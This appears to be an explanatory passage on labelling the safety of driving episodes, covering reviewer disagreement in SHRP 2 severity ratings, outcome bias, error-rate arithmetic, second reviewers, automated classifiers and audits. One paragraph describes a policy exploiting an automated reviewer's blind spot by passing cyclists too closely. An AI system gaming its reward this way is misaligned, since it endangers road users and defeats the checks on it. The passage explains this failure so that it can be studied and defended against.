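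These averages cover 75 questions per event, including easy ones, such as whether an airbag deployed. Reviewers repeated their own answers less than 80% of the time when asked what had set off the conflict or what evasive manoeuvre the driver had made. A learner that has to work out which step was at fault needs this kind of information.

Severity is harder still. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, asked three experienced reviewers to rate SHRP 2 near-crashes on a four-level scale, from critical to low. The reviewers worked separately and saw the events in different random orders. The last row of the table shows what three people choosing levels at random would achieve:

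| Guidance | Events | All three agreed | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short phrase for each level | 76 | 22% | 66% |
| Full written definitions | 32 | 9% | 53% |
| Revised definitions, a criteria chart and 17 worked examples | 32 | 25% | 75% |
| The same guidance, larger test | 100 | 32% | 77% |
| Random choice | | 6% | 34% |

Agreement fell when the team first introduced detailed definitions. One reviewer was new then, and all three were still learning to estimate speeds and distances from video. Worked examples and clearer instructions later raised agreement above its starting level, but all three reviewers still gave the same rating to fewer than a third of events. The largest disagreements involved pedestrians, cyclists and reversing vehicles. McClafferty and Walker suggest that fatigue may also have affected the last round, which took several shifts.

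Some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between the reviewers. McClafferty and Walker list the ratings and reasons for ten disputed events from the first round. In one, a car swerved round pedestrians in the rain. Two reviewers rated it critical, while the third rated it moderate because the driver was attentive and had time to prepare. If the top two levels counted as violations, one reviewer would have flagged none of the ten events, another four, and the last nine. These are hand-picked disagreements, so the typical gap is smaller, but more labels from the same three people would not remove it.

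Clinicians disagree about care at least as much. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 doctors reviewed 111 hospital deaths and judged whether better care could have prevented them. The reliability of their ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Judging a decision by its result

A reviewer who watches a whole episode knows how it ended, which can affect how they judge the decisions made during it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury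 was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

This *outcome bias* affects episode labels in particular, like the earlier "safe" label for a driver who speeds past an empty blind junction. With enough episodes, a learner can still infer that speeding there is dangerous, because it leads to collisions more often than slowing down does. Clinicians who review whole patient courses face the same problem, because the notes show whether the patient survived.

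A developer can reduce outcome bias by stopping the video before the result and asking reviewers whether the driving was acceptable up to that point. This removes some useful evidence, since the next few seconds may show whether a gap was large enough.

### What each kind of error does

A reviewer can pass an unsafe episode or flag a safe one. When violations are rare, even a low rate of false flags produces more mistakes than correct flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 episodes are unsafe, and that a reviewer misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones:

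| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe episodes | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The reviewer judges 97.9% of episodes correctly, but 69% of the flags are wrong. Only 1% of episodes should be flagged, so a reviewer who passed every episode would be right 99% of the time.

The effect on the policy depends on the method. Cloning the passed episodes works fairly well here, because only about one in 1,000 is unsafe. SafeMIL and OSIL learn from a set of undesirable episodes, but more than two thirds of that set would be harmless driving.

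The effect of the errors also depends on whether they are concentrated in one kind of behaviour. Suppose that 300 of the safe episodes contain a brisk but harmless merge, and that 180 of the 198 false flags are on these episodes. RLSF would estimate a 40% chance (120/300) that such a merge is safe. It would give the merge a cost of 1, and the policy would learn to wait on the slip road. If the false flags were spread evenly, the estimate would be 98% and the merge would have a cost of 0.

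Reviewers' misses can also be concentrated in one kind of violation, and RLSF assigns no cost to a danger that reviewers usually miss. This can happen even when the overall miss rate is 10%. For example, if reviewers miss 10 of 100 unsafe episodes, all 10 could be among the 12 in which a car passes a cyclist too closely.

Errors also distort the measured violation rate, which is 2.88% in this example instead of 1%. A developer who knows both error rates can correct it:

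true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-flag rate) = (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to error in the false-flag rate. If that rate were really 2.5%, the same flags would imply a violation rate of 0.43%.

### Second reviewers

A second opinion can reduce either kind of error, depending on who gets the final say. The following figures assume that every reviewer has the error rates above and that their mistakes are independent:

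| Procedure | Unsafe episodes missed | Safe episodes flagged | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Another reviewer must confirm each flag | 19 | 4 | 10,288 |
| Another reviewer checks each passed episode | 1 | 392 | 19,712 |
| Two review everything, and a third settles disagreements | 3 | 12 | 20,406 |

Confirming flags takes little labour and removes nearly all the false ones, but it almost doubles the number of missed violations. Finding missed violations takes a lot of labour because somebody has to review thousands of uneventful episodes again. Settling disagreements with a third opinion (*adjudication*) reduces both kinds of error but takes about twice the labour.

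SHRP 2's second check covered only events that a reviewer had already coded as crashes or near-crashes, and a third person settled disagreements. The check could correct details or remove a false event, but it could not recover an event that the first reviewer had rejected. The second person also checked the first reviewer's answers rather than coding the event independently, so the first answers may have influenced the second.

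Real mistakes are not fully independent either. If a van hid the cyclist from the camera in six of the ten missed episodes, no number of extra reviewers would find those six. Reviewers who trained on the same examples may also agree on the same wrong answer.

### Automated reviewers

Software can reduce the amount of video that people have to watch. In SHRP 2, one trigger flagged sudden changes in a car's direction, but only 3% of the moments it flagged were real conflicts. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* describes a classifier that filters this kind of trigger before people see the video. The classifier removed 42% of the invalid triggers and kept 92% of the crashes and 81% of the near-crashes.

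Suppose that the trigger selects 10,000 harmless moments, 100 crashes and 200 near-crashes. The filter would cut reviews from 10,300 to 6,054, but it would also discard eight crashes and 38 near-crashes before anyone saw them. That loss may be acceptable when collecting training examples, but it is serious when measuring how safe a policy is, especially if the lost events have something in common.

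AI models that interpret video can answer broader questions, but their overall accuracy can hide what they miss. In the driving test by Sun and colleagues, the model that found only 8% of the threats was still right half the time, and the one trained on human answers was right 83% of the time. If the trained model were equally accurate on safe and unsafe episodes, it would catch 83 of the 100 unsafe episodes in the earlier example and wrongly flag 1,683 safe ones. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct, so a model that seems useful on a balanced test could overwhelm the people who check its flags.

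An automated reviewer makes the same mistake every time. If it fails to recognise close passing as dangerous, a policy trained on its labels can earn reward by passing closely in every episode. Testing the finished policy with the same model would miss the problem, so the final test needs a different source of judgment.

### What an audit can detect

An *audit* is a careful second review of a random sample. It measures false flags easily. If an auditor re-examines 100 of the 288 flagged episodes and finds that 31 are unsafe, the share of correct flags is probably between 22% and 41%, so the developer would know that most flags are wrong.

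Missed violations are much harder to measure. If the auditor re-examines 500 of the 9,712 passed episodes, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of the ten unsafe ones. The auditor could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that at most 0.6% of the passed episodes, or about 58, are unsafe. The first reviewer could have missed 39% of all violations instead of 10%, and the auditor would be unable to tell the difference.

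Hiding known violations among ordinary episodes is more efficient. If a reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted violations, their true miss rate for violations of that kind is probably between 5% and 18%. SHRP 2's regular tests similarly used events that senior staff had already coded. However, planted episodes can only test whether reviewers notice dangers that somebody has already recognised.

Auditors who watch the same video share the first reviewer's blind spots. Finding the errors they both miss requires evidence from another source. SHRP 2 staff looked for new damage when they saw a participant's car and took crash reports from drivers, then searched the video to confirm the event. A hospital could similarly compare its labels with later complaints or readmissions, and a robot operator could inspect the gripper for wear that no camera recorded.
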